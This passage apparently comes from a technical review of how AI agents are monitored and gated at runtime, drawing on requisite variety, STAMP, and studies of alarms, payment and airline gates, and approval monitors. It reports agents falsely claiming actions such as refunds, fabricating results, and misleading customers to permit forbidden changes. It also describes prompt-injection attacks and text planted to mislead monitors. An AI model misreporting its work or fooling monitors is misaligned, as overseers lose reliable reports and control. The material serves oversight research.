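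Designers can sometimes prove that such limits hold. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models the logic that governs an agent's actions, budget and obligations as a system with 273 reachable states. Five requirements hold in every state, including that the agent acts within its budget and that no tool call runs without a capability token, a digital permit for that action. The checker used for this proof also flagged all five models that were deliberately broken to test it. The proof covers the model, so it applies to a deployed agent only if the real software behaves the same way.

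*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues that designers of open agent systems should plan for failures they cannot rule out by limiting the authority they delegate and making recovery a primary concern. This advice is sound for money and data but works less well for harms that nobody can count or reverse. For example, once someone has read a confidential email, caps and backups cannot undo the harm.

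### Requisite variety

In 1956, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, which writers on AI oversight now often cite. Suppose that eight different disturbances can strike a system and a regulator has two possible responses. If different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, each outcome can come from at most two disturbances, one for each response. The eight disturbances must then produce at least four outcomes, so the regulator cannot hold the system to a single one.

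Wang and colleagues state the law in terms of variety, which is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. If *V*(*E*) is the variety of the environment and *V*(*R*) that of the regulator, the variety left in the outcome satisfies

*V*(*E*′) ≥ *V*(*E*) − *V*(*R*)

With base-2 logarithms, the example gives 3 − 1 = 2, which corresponds to four outcomes. But their statement leaves out the condition that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. Without it, the inequality is false, because a single response, such as a reset, can turn all eight disturbances into the same outcome. Their information version, in which the uncertainty of the outcome is at least the entropy of the disturbance minus the capacity of the channel, has the same problem. Unlike Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, it has no term for what the actions can achieve without information.

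A gate that can only allow or block has very little variety, but it can still stop a million different wrong payments if it can tell them from correct ones. Blocking gives every bad request the same outcome, which is that no payment takes place. With the missing condition included, the law therefore does not limit the gate to handling a few kinds of bad request.

The law does apply to correcting payments. If the agent has misread a thousand invoices, each in a different way, correcting the payments requires a thousand different amounts. A gate with two possible outputs cannot produce those amounts and can only send the agent back to try again.

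Wang and colleagues also apply the law to agents themselves. They argue that an agent can complete tasks robustly only if its possible outputs and its internal states each have at least as much variety as its environment. They do not measure any of these quantities, and it is hard to see how anyone could count the distinguishable situations in, for example, an accounts department. Their argument is an analogy, and their practical advice, such as giving agents flexible tools and well-organised memory, would need its own evidence.

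*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) makes a more careful argument. It applies Ashby's law to argue that an audit at a single point in time is the wrong kind of oversight for agents that keep generating new behaviour, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". More usefully, it explains what a record must contain before anyone can use it for oversight. In one example, agent A is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and agent B is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log shows that each agent stayed within its permissions, but it does not show whether B's message drew on what A had read, and therefore whether confidential information reached the traders. To show this, the log would need labels for the type of source and destination, and a link between the reading and the message.

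If Janssen is right, logging more actions without those labels and links would do little to answer such questions. Janssen has designed an experiment in which panels of experts try to answer the same questions using different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists requisite variety among the requirements for control, along with the ability to set goals and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The paper uses "variety" broadly, to include how quickly a system can react and how far it can reach. Sensing can fail through bias, readings that are too coarse, indicators that lag behind events, or complete loss of the sensor. The framework is a checklist rather than a theorem, but an operator can apply it to a particular monitor. The invoice gate, for example, has a decision rule and can intervene,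 but it has no reading of where the money goes.

### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used a similar approach. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats accidents as failures to keep a system within its safety limits, whether or not a part has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems that contain AI. In STAMP, a controller acts on a process through actuators and receives feedback through sensors. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is a set of assumptions about how the process works. Accidents can happen when the controller omits a necessary action, takes an unnecessary one, acts at the wrong time, or continues an action for too long or stops it too soon.

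Feedback may be incorrect, missing or delayed, and the process model may then stop matching reality without anyone noticing. The invoice gate's process model consists of its programmer's assumptions, for example that the tool pays in dollars and that the directory is right. If the tool switches to pounds, the first assumption becomes false, although each part still does what its designer intended. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which concerns agents that companies deploy internally, argues against analysing parts separately because interactions between them can create a hazard even when no part has failed.

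Barrett and colleagues also describe how an organisation may relax its precautions after a period without accidents, having decided they were unnecessary. A monitor that cannot detect a failure makes this mistake easier to make, because its log looks the same whether or not the failure is happening. In the directory example, a manager who reads the gate's log on day 50 would find no more alarms than on day 1, even though 500 entries are now wrong.

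STAMP is a method for working through a system and listing the feedback that each controller lacks, but it does not prove anything about what a monitor can detect. There is still little evidence that this method helps with AI. Barrett and colleagues demonstrated their framework on one hypothetical system, an intelligence agency's agent that searches chats for bomb threats, and considered only human controllers. They did not compare it with other frameworks, and they note that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

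### Whether a rule monitor already has feedback

One might object that a rule monitor is not an open-loop controller. The monitors in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) read the user's messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes an agent's whole run as a closed-loop process in which the harness is the controller, because it checks each result and determines what the model receives next. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (2026) treats a monitor that warns or blocks as a feedback regulator, which can itself cause disturbances if it intervenes too readily.

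The objection is correct about the agent's actions. The gate measures each request, and when it blocks a second payment of invoice 2041, the agent does something else. This is a closed loop, and it keeps the payments that go through within the rules.

However, the feedback loop here is closed around the agent's requests, not the number of wrong entries in the directory. When the agent requests a payment to Harlow Paper, the tool sends the money to the wrong account, and the bank reports success because that account exists. The gate's next decision would be the same if the money had gone to the right account, so the gate runs in open loop with respect to outcomes.

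Tool results fall somewhere between the two. Some only confirm that a system accepted a request. *Towards an Agent Operating System* warns that status code 200, which a web server returns to report success, is no evidence that the work is correct. Other results measure the outcome. If the harness obtains a statement from Harlow Paper of the payments it has received, a fixed rule can compare it with the gate's log and raise an alarm when a payment is missing. This rule is no more complex than the cap, but it closes the loop around the arrival of the money. *Physical AI* likewise describes open-loop and closed-loop control as the ends of a spectrum. An operator therefore has to check, for each outcome that matters, whether anything the monitor receives would change if that outcome went wrong.

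Even a monitor that measures the outcome may not correct it. *From Refusal to Recovery* notes that AI systems typically respond to a warning by refusing to act, which is not always safe and provides no way to recover. If the company responds to an alarm about missing payments by suspending all payments, no more money is sent to the wrong place, but the directory still contains 500 wrong entries and the suppliers still haven't been paid.

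The agent might notice the problem itself, since it receives the results of its own actions and can read its mail. Wang and colleagues warn against relying on this. They use the term "feedback blindness" for the tendency of language models to repeat an earlier plan without taking new results into account. The gate can also block an agent that does respond correctly. Suppose the payment for invoice 2041 went to a stranger's account because Harlow Paper's entry was garbled. A clerk has since repaired the entry, and Harlow Paper sends a reminder. The agent establishes that the supplier never received the money and requests the payment again. Paying is now correct, but the gate blocks the request because invoice 2041 is already in the log.

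## What fixed monitors have caught in tests

A fixed monitor's miss rate in practice depends on which failures agents make and what evidence those failures leave in the record. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested two kinds of monitor on the same runs, so they can be compared directly.

### A statistical alarm and three fixed checks

The first kind is a statistical alarm. At each step it turns the agent's behaviour into a list of numbers, covering the text the agent wrote, how confident the model was in its words, the tool it used and how long the step took. A small predictor, fitted only to healthy runs, forecasts the numbers for the next step. Write *z*ₜ for the forecast error at step *t*, scaled so that 0 is typical of healthy runs. The alarm adds these errors up:

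*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *κ*)

The constant *κ* allows for ordinary variation. If *κ* is 0.5, a single error of 3 raises the sum to 2.5, and five typical steps bring it back to 0. Ten errors of 1 in a row raise it from 0 to 5. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold that few healthy runs reach. The monitor's rules are fitted rather than written by hand, and they stay fixed afterward.

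The second kind consists of three hand-written checks. One uses the tool results the agent received to recompute the total it reports. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. The third confirms that each tool result has a format the tool can return. For the invoice agent, these checks might add up the bills it opened, confirm that it looked up each purchase order, and reject a supplier lookup that returned an error page. None of the checks requires the correct answer or a set of healthy runs.

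Dubey compared the alarm with the first two checks:

| Runs | Totals check | With required calls | False alarms from checks | Statistical alarm | False alarms from alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| More random sampling | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| 120 new runs | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 | not reported | not reported |

The last row matters most because it covers new runs on different tasks. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in the first test and left them unchanged for the new runs. The checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of the eight runs in which the agent had made something up.

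Depending on the test, 32% to 42% of the failures caught were found only by the required-call check. The agents often skipped a step and then reported a total that agreed with the results they did have. The check works only if someone can list the necessary calls in advance. An accounts department can do that for paying an invoice, but probably not for finding out why sales fell last month.

Dubey tested the format check more widely. It raised no alarm on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had deliberately corrupted what the agent read. It also caught 44% of the runs with planted loops, but none of the runs with any other class of planted failure. When it fired, it nearly always did so within one step of the start of the problem.

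Most of the agents in the study ran on small open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion). The one commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models probably make fewer arithmetic errors and skip fewer calls, so the same checks might catch a smaller share of their failures.

### The same monitors when failures are rare

In Dubey's first test, 57 of the 120 runs failed. The statistical alarm caught 31 of them and raised 11 false alarms, so about three in four alarms were correct. Few operators would deploy an agent that fails half the time. Suppose instead that 50 runs in 1,000 fail:

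correct alarms: 0.54 × 50 = 27
false alarms: 0.17 × 950 ≈ 160

The monitor is the same, but now only about one alarm in seven is correct. Reviewers would examine nearly 190 runs to find 27 failures, and the monitor would miss the other 23.

The two fixed checks would catch 48 of the 50. Their false alarms are harder to predict. They raised none in 63 correct runs, but that is too few runs to show that the true rate is zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability of no false alarm in 63 runs is (1 − *p*)⁶³, which is still 5% when *p* is 4.6%. At that rate, the checks would raise about 44 false alarms in 950 correct runs, almost as many as their 48 correct alarms. The 64 correct runs in the replication give nearly the same upper limit on the rate. The format check raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, which puts its upper limit near 0.16%, or fewer than two false alarms in 950 runs.

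A test can also contain too few correct runs to estimate the false-alarm rate well. When Dubey ran the checks unchanged on an agent using Llama 3.1, they caught all 110 failures and raised no alarms on the ten correct runs. A monitor that flagged every run would also have caught all 110, so the false-alarm rate matters too, and with only ten correct runs the true rate could be as high as 26%.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for repeated cycles in the actions of SWE-agent, a coding agent. At its normal setting, the monitor scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But the runs it flagged were only 1.02 times as likely to fail as runs in general, so an alarm was almost no help in predicting failure. With a much stricter threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 11.3%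 of failures. According to the paper, the rules need retuning for other sets of runs.

False alarms are also a problem with newer models. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% ended with the agent claiming it had done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Hand-written text patterns can recognise such a claim, but they also match agents that really did issue the refund, because those agents use the same words.

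Advani therefore trained a classifier on the text of the runs. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were wrong. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, not to act alone. The classifier ranked runs better than the five language models Advani tried as judges, which tended to take confident closing messages as evidence of success.

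### Detection by kind of failure

Dubey also planted specific failures in agents' runs and measured how many the statistical alarm caught. Results varied widely across nine sets of runs, not all of which contained every kind of failure:

| Planted failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same steps | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
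| Garbled tool results | 5–50% |
| Wrong document returned | 0–20% |

The paper gives these ranges without a false-alarm rate for each set. The pattern still makes sense, because an agent stuck in a loop behaves differently from a healthy one, while an agent that reads the wrong document may behave as usual. Slow changes of goal also did not trigger the alarm, since each step differed only slightly from the one before.

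Planted failures may be easier to catch than natural ones. Of 30 runs in which Dubey planted nothing, 11 failed. Seven of these were silent aborts, in which the agent stopped without answering. A five-line check flagged any run whose final step was empty or contained only a tool call. It caught all seven aborts and raised no false alarms in the 30 runs. The agent made up a count in three other runs, and the statistical alarm caught one. But the alarm also fired on 36% of healthy runs, even after Dubey refitted it to healthy runs with the same amount of random sampling, so one catch in three is no evidence that it can detect fabrication.

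Dubey planned a larger test of fabrication but found only two candidate cases in 55 runs. This was below the preset minimum of ten, so Dubey drew no conclusion. When Dubey provoked agents into fabricating, the fixed checks caught all 26 cases. Only two runs in that test were healthy, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

The statistical alarm also failed when Dubey fitted it to Qwen 2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools. It flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones only 52.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After Dubey refitted it to healthy Llama runs, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones 88.5% of the time. An operator who switches models would therefore have to collect healthy runs and set the thresholds again. The fixed checks needed no such adjustment because they compare parts of the same run.

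An alarm that ranks runs well can still catch few failures once a threshold is set. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, the alarm ranked failures correctly 74.5% of the time. But when Dubey set the threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, the alarm caught only 4.8% of failures, no better than raising alarms at random. 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, which left the alarm little time to accumulate evidence.

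### Generic rules against planted instructions

Agents can also fail because an attacker is trying to make them misbehave. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports what five generic rules would have caught in recorded runs. Each rule requires approval before a risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data outside. The largest test used GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the text an agent reads.

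The rules fired on 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In banking tasks, they caught 97% of successful attacks but also fired on 79% of the roughly two dozen harmless runs. The user in AgentDojo speaks only once, at the start, so no approval could appear in the record. A rule that required approval for a payment therefore fired on every payment.

A more specific rule, which fired only when the agent sent money to an account that had not appeared in earlier account data, did better than the generic payment rule. It flagged 24% of harmless banking runs instead of 44%, though detection fell from 79% to 70%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but in 700 harmless runs from many models, the more specific rule also removed 75 false alarms and added none.

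The five generic rules were much weaker on R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent records. They flagged 23.6% of 301 unsafe records and 16.3% of 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved the meaning of text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak. Extra rules also helped little with this sort of case in *AgentTrust*.

### Well-formed calls and wrong answers

A monitor that confirms every tool call is valid can still miss a wrong answer. Gurram (2026) studied this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Because the tools were simulated, Gurram could recompute what they should have returned and compare that with each answer.

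Gurram's monitor withheld the agent's answer after a second invalid or failed tool call, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 475 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, it withheld 186 answers. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong. The agent got 70% of all the tasks wrong, so withholding 186 answers at random would have stopped about 130 errors. Part of the difference between 100 and 130 may be chance, because the model's results vary between identical runs, but the test gives no evidence that the monitor identified wrong answers better than random withholding would.

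The same monitor looked useful in a less careful evaluation. Gurram first scored 600 tasks by checking whether each answer contained words from a reference text. By that measure, the monitor reduced wrong answers from 56% of tasks to 33%. But it withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to 37%. Any monitor that blocks enough work will reduce the number of errors, so a fair test has to compare it with blocking the same amount at random.

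The rule about unsupported numbers was especially poor, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as figures the tools should have returned. Dubey tested a similar rule that checked only amounts of money and accepted sums of returned figures, and it raised no false alarms on 25 healthy runs.

Gurram tested the effect of valid but wrong calls by replacing one argument in the agent's first call, such as changing the city in a weather request from London to Manchester. Across 1,085 matched pairs of runs by seven models, this raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered run's calls all passed validation, the error rate rose from 26% to 71%. Yet the monitor's rule about invalid calls fired on 3.2% of 374 altered runs and 3.5% of the unaltered runs of the same tasks.

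A call that names Manchester when the user asked for a different city raises no error, because Manchester is a valid city. Entering 4,180 for an invoice of 1,840 also raises no error, because 4,180 is a valid amount. A rule could catch either mistake by comparing the argument with the user's request or the invoice. Gurram tried this kind of check on recorded runs, and it separated altered runs from unaltered ones, though partly because of how the test was constructed.

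Some agents reported tool results without making any tool calls. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on which of 13 models was used. In most cases, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without carrying out the request. The rule about unsupported numbers missed these cases because there were no tool results to compare with the answer. A required-call check like Dubey's would catch them because the log would not contain the call.

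### Evidence that nobody used

Evidence of a failure is often in the record long before the run ends. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed multi-agent runs, mostly on research questions. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents failed to act on it in 88% of those cases. In one run, a verification agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

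An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that still relied on the mistaken belief, and the problem returned.

Instances of Claude read and labelled the runs. The researchers have not measured how well these labels agree with human judgement, except on 88 runs where people had already labelled the decisive mistake. In 59% of those runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label. Human review could therefore change the exact percentages.

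According to the labels, an independent judge that reads the unused evidence could have reached 74% of the failures, rules for ending stalled runs 40%, and a requirement to record the source of each stored fact 38%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place. Every run in the study failed, so the study also doesn't measure how often the controls would have fired on correct work.

### Unchecked failures and invisible ones

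The misses in these tests include both unchecked failures, which change the record in a way that no rule checks, and invisible failures, which leave the same record as correct work.

Some of the unchecked failures were easy to find. In Wang and colleagues' material, agents passed placeholders such as "path_to_local_copy" to tools that reported success, and a rule could search for these strings. A plain text search also found that in 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these runs, the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had originally attributed 21 of those 25 failures to a different agent.

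*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes an agent that mistook the first row of data for column names while combining three files of hourly measurements. The program ran without an error, but the merged table had 260 times as many rows as expected. An existing fixed rule, which warns when a table grows more than fivefold, caught the problem on a 100-row sample. This is a single case, and the paper does not report how often the rules miss errors or raise false alarms.

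*Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes five rules that the operators of a working system wrote to search their agents' text for signs of past failures, such as error codes inside a news digest. It classifies 16 of 24 past incidents as leaving no trace in that text, for example because a process had died or someone had failed to deploy a file. A better text rule would not have caught any of these 16, though a check on whether the process was running might have caught some.

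In offline tests, the rules caught all six examples of known failures and raised no alarms on four sound texts. They caught none of four new kinds of fabrication, including an invented conference acceptance. An invented acceptance can be worded just like a real one, but a monitor with access to the source material could check the claim against that material. The rules raised no alarms during 12 days of live use, so the operators could not calculate what share of live alarms would be correct.

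A check may also raise no alerts because it has stopped working. The same operators once found that 67 of their checks had been executing empty strings for months. They now test each detector by switching it off and confirming that the past failure it is meant to catch gets through.

Dubey's three checks also miss some errors. Suppose a tool reads the Harlow Paper invoice and returns 1,480 instead of 1,840. The number has the right format, the agent has made every required call, and its total matches the tool's result, so all three checks pass and the wrong amount is paid. Dubey concludes that catching an error like this requires a reference from outside the run.

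## Adding observation of the environment

When a tool misreads an invoice, the purchase order can serve as an outside reference. If the harness passes the purchase order to the monitor, a fixed rule can compare its amount with the amount the tool reported. The rule can be as short as the payment cap and never change, because the only addition is to what the monitor observes.

An extra record helps only if it differs depending on whether the agent did the work correctly, so a second copy of the invoice would add nothing. An operator can get useful evidence before or after the payment, or from another party's books.

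### Looking up the record before paying

Suppose the company keeps purchase orders in one database and suppliers' verified bank accounts in another. The gate can read both:

```
for a proposed payment (supplier, invoice, amount):
    order   = purchase order for this invoice
    account = account the payment tool would pay
    if order is missing or order.amount != amount:   block
    if account != verified account of supplier:      block
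    otherwise: allow
```

The agent misreads invoice 2041 and requests 4,180, which is under the cap of 5,000. The gate fetches the purchase order, finds 1,840 and blocks the payment. The agent tries again with the right amount. The gate then queries the payment tool for the account number it would use and compares it with the verified one. If the faulty import has garbled Harlow Paper's entry in the tool's directory, the two numbers differ and the gate blocks this payment too.

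The lookup also causes new false alarms. If Harlow Paper adds a delivery charge of 25, the bill comes to 1,865 and the gate blocks it. A 2% tolerance would allow this bill and still block the payment of 4,180, but it would also let through a misreading of 1,840 as 1,804.

### Four gates for an airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates of this kind on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, including calls the policy forbids. In 78% of the tasks that an agent based on GPT-4o-mini failed, the database was wrong and no tool had reported an error.

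Each gate is a short hand-written function. It receives the proposed call and the current state of the database, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It calls no model and changes no data. To audit the gates, Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call:

| Gate | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
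| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that fails the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken | 161 | 161 |
| Read first | Changing a record that the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against policy | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

With all four gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over five runs of each task. Fifteen further runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%. The repeated runs make luck an unlikely explanation, but they used the same tasks. Nobody has tested the gates on tasks that the gates' authors had not seen.

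The gain came mostly from tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, an increase that could be due to chance.

In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. Agents can also supply the false information themselves. Fayyazi and colleagues examined published airline runs by four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted before 26% of 227 forbidden changes, but never before any of 667 permitted changes. In one run, Claude told a customer on 15 May that a booking made on 12 May was less than 24 hours old, then refunded $490. A gate that calculated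 the booking's age from the two dates would have stopped the refund, regardless of what the customer or the agent had said.

### When the airline gates did not help

The cancellation gate provided nearly all the benefit. When Reddy and colleagues removed it from a set of five candidate gates, success fell by two percentage points, while removing any one of the others raised success by three to six points. Differences this small could be noise, but they are not evidence that the other gates helped the agent finish its tasks. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. Because it returned the same verdict every time, the mistake was easy to find, but this consistency did not prevent it.

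A correct block can also leave the agent stuck. In one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five runs. Gates add little where the tools already refuse forbidden calls. On eight shop tasks with such tools, successes fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37 with gates, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

A stronger agent, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four gates, but this test had only five runs per task, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.4 to 20.8 points. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) found a similar gain on the airline tasks with a gate compiled from the policy, which raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The success rate of a smaller Qwen model stayed the same because it rarely attempted a forbidden change, so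 the gate had almost nothing to block.

Some of these gains may come from the information the agent receives rather than from blocking its actions. When Zhang and colleagues showed Qwen3-235B the relevant state without enforcing anything, it reached 52%, nearly as much as with the gate. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations their gates returned may have helped their agent in the same way. But showing the agent the state is not always enough. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent worked through a project whose steps could be finished, blocked or cancelled. An accurate checklist raised its success from 38% to 55%, while a gate that refused out-of-order steps raised it to 98%.

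### Fetching the fact that decides

The airline gates work because the deciding facts are in a database that the gate already reads. In CAPE-Bench, the deciding fact may be somewhere the agent has not looked yet, and until it appears, no monitor can do better than guessing. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore tested a gate with two components. The first fetches the deciding fact before the agent acts. In the cloud-cost task, for example, it could look up the cluster and find that nobody is allowed to stop it. The second judges whether the action is authorised.

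The judging component in these tests was not a fixed rule. It was either a detector that reads the agent's own activations or a second model, Qwen3.8, that reads the agent's run:

| Agent | What judges the action | Detection score | Runs with a false alarm | Coverage when the agent had not seen the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | Detector on its own activations | 0.96 | 4.4% | 99% |
| gpt-oss | Detector on its own activations | 0.78 | not reported | not reported |
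| gpt-oss | Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 3.7% | 95% |

The detection score covers violations by agents that had already seen the fact. Guessing would score 0.5. The 0.78 for gpt-oss is weak evidence, because a placebo version of the detector scored 0.76. Qwen3.8 scored 0.28 higher than its placebo. The last column depends on the lookup, since without it the judge would have had no evidence to assess.

In a live test with 1,296 gpt-oss runs per condition, the two-part gate cut the share of runs with violations from 13.7% to 4.2%. Task success fell by 4.6 percentage points, more than the limit the researchers had set in advance.

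A fixed rule could replace the judge whenever the fetched fact is a field that code can match, though Fayyazi and colleagues did not test this.

The harness can also give the fetched fact to the agent. Fayyazi and colleagues placed open-weight agents at 99 points where another agent had broken the airline's policy. When they let the agents continue, gpt-oss also broke the policy in 40% of cases and Gemma-4 in 15%. Neither broke it when the history included a lookup that returned "not allowed". Most of these violations apparently happened because the lookup was missing, not because the agent ignored a rule it knew. A gate is still needed for agents that read the fact and go ahead anyway, as some did in CAPE-Bench.

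### Checking afterwards that the payment happened

A gate that has read every relevant record still cannot confirm what the tool does after the gate says "allow". If the payment tool has switched from dollars to pounds, the request looks correct and the purchase order matches. A second fixed rule can inspect the result:

```
after a payment (supplier, invoice, amount):
    entry = the bank's record of the transfer
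    if there is no entry yet:                        unknown, look again later
    if amount, currency and account all match:       confirmed
    otherwise:                                       alarm
```

The agent pays invoice 2041, and the tool reports that the bank has accepted the payment. The monitor queries the bank immediately and finds no entry, so it records "unknown". The next morning the entry shows 1,840 pounds, and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm comes too late to stop the incorrect payment, but the company can fix the tool before the next one.

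*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends the third answer, "unknown", because many systems take time to show a change. A check that treated a missing entry as a failure might lead the agent to pay again. The check should only read data, so that repeating it does no harm. It also has to cover the whole effect. A rule that compared the amounts but ignored the currency would confirm a payment in the wrong currency.

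Checking the actual state of the environment can make an agent's reports more accurate even when it can't correct the agent's actions. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), some actions took only partial effect, but the tool's response overstated what they had done. Adding a state check raised the share of correct final claims by 52 percentage points across 27 pairs of runs (95% interval 26 to 78). The benefit depended on the model. In the study's main verification tests, a GPT agent gained nothing because it already reported cautiously.

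Agents can report their work more accurately without doing it better. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on computer-aided design tasks. Requiring them to verify their work almost eliminated unverified claims of success, but silent failures changed only marginally.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking before the action where possible, because a test run afterwards passes if it does not cover the part that went wrong. For payments, neither check can replace the other, because the gate beforehand compares the request with what the company owes, while the later check compares it with what the bank sent.

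### Comparing records kept by different parties

Some errors pass both checks. Electricity bills, for example, often have no purchase order, so the company might exempt them from that rule. If the tool misreads such a bill as 1,480 instead of 1,840, the agent requests 1,480, the bank sends 1,480, and the company's log agrees with the bank's. The supplier's own books do not agree, because they show 360 still owing. A weekly rule can compare them:

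```
for each payment in the gate's log older than ten days:
    if the supplier's statement shows no matching receipt:    alarm
    if the statement shows part of that invoice still unpaid: alarm
```

The first condition also detects money that reached a stranger's account. The ten days allow for transfers still on their way, but the alarm may then come too late for the bank to recall the money.

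The comparison is useful only if the two records can go wrong separately. Suppose each is wrong for 1% of payments. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for one payment in 10,000, and the rule misses those errors only when both records are wrong in the same way. If one record is a nightly copy of the other, both contain the same error for one payment in 100, and the comparison catches none of these errors. This happens when a backup inherits the directory's garbled account numbers.

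### Counting sources instead of votes

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) measured how much independent records help when models do the judging. In a simulation, four small open-weight models judged whether to approve supplier payments. Each model judged every payment three times, using a different source each time: the invoice email, the company's vendor record or the supplier's web portal. Each combination of model and source counted as one monitor, for a total of twelve. The tests included attacks that falsified a source and attacks that added misleading text.

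The monitors' wrong approvals and wrong blocks had different causes. Almost all approvals of false payments came from monitors that had read a compromised source, and monitors that read other sources were unaffected. Misleading text in the agent's note about the payment could make monitors block correct payments whichever source they used, because all twelve read the note.

Zanolini compared ordinary vote counts with a rule that approves a payment when the approving monitors have read at least two different sources. In a test with criteria fixed beforehand, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote count chosen on training data blocked 7.4%. Both approved about 0.1% of false payments. A simple majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments.

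The test also found a case that no way of combining the twelve verdicts could handle. Let *M* be the set of all monitors, *A* any set that some attack can mislead into approving a false payment, and *R* any set that some attack can mislead into blocking a correct one. A rule that never makes either mistake exists only if

*A* ∪ *R* ≠ *M* for every such *A* and *R*

One attack led ten of the twelve monitors to block correct payments. The two that still approved them had both read the invoice. Any rule that allowed the correct payments would have to accept approval from those two alone. But a forged invoice could lead the same two monitors to approve a false payment, so the rule would allow that payment too.

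Adding a fixed rule engine solved this. The engine compares the payment's fields with the vendor record and ignores all text, so misleading notes do not affect it. It still approved correct payments during the same attack, so the approvals came from two sources. With this thirteenth monitor, a safe rule existed for every attack measured, and the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments. The engine would have had little effect in a majority vote, because ten misled models would have outvoted it.

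The engine's immunity to misleading text matters less with stronger models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored the text written to mislead the small models and were misled only when someone had altered the facts in the source they were reading. Independent sources mattered as much as before, since a forged invoice deceived these models too. Opus also had its own weakness, refusing 30% of correct payments when a line in the invoice email looked like a trace of tampering.

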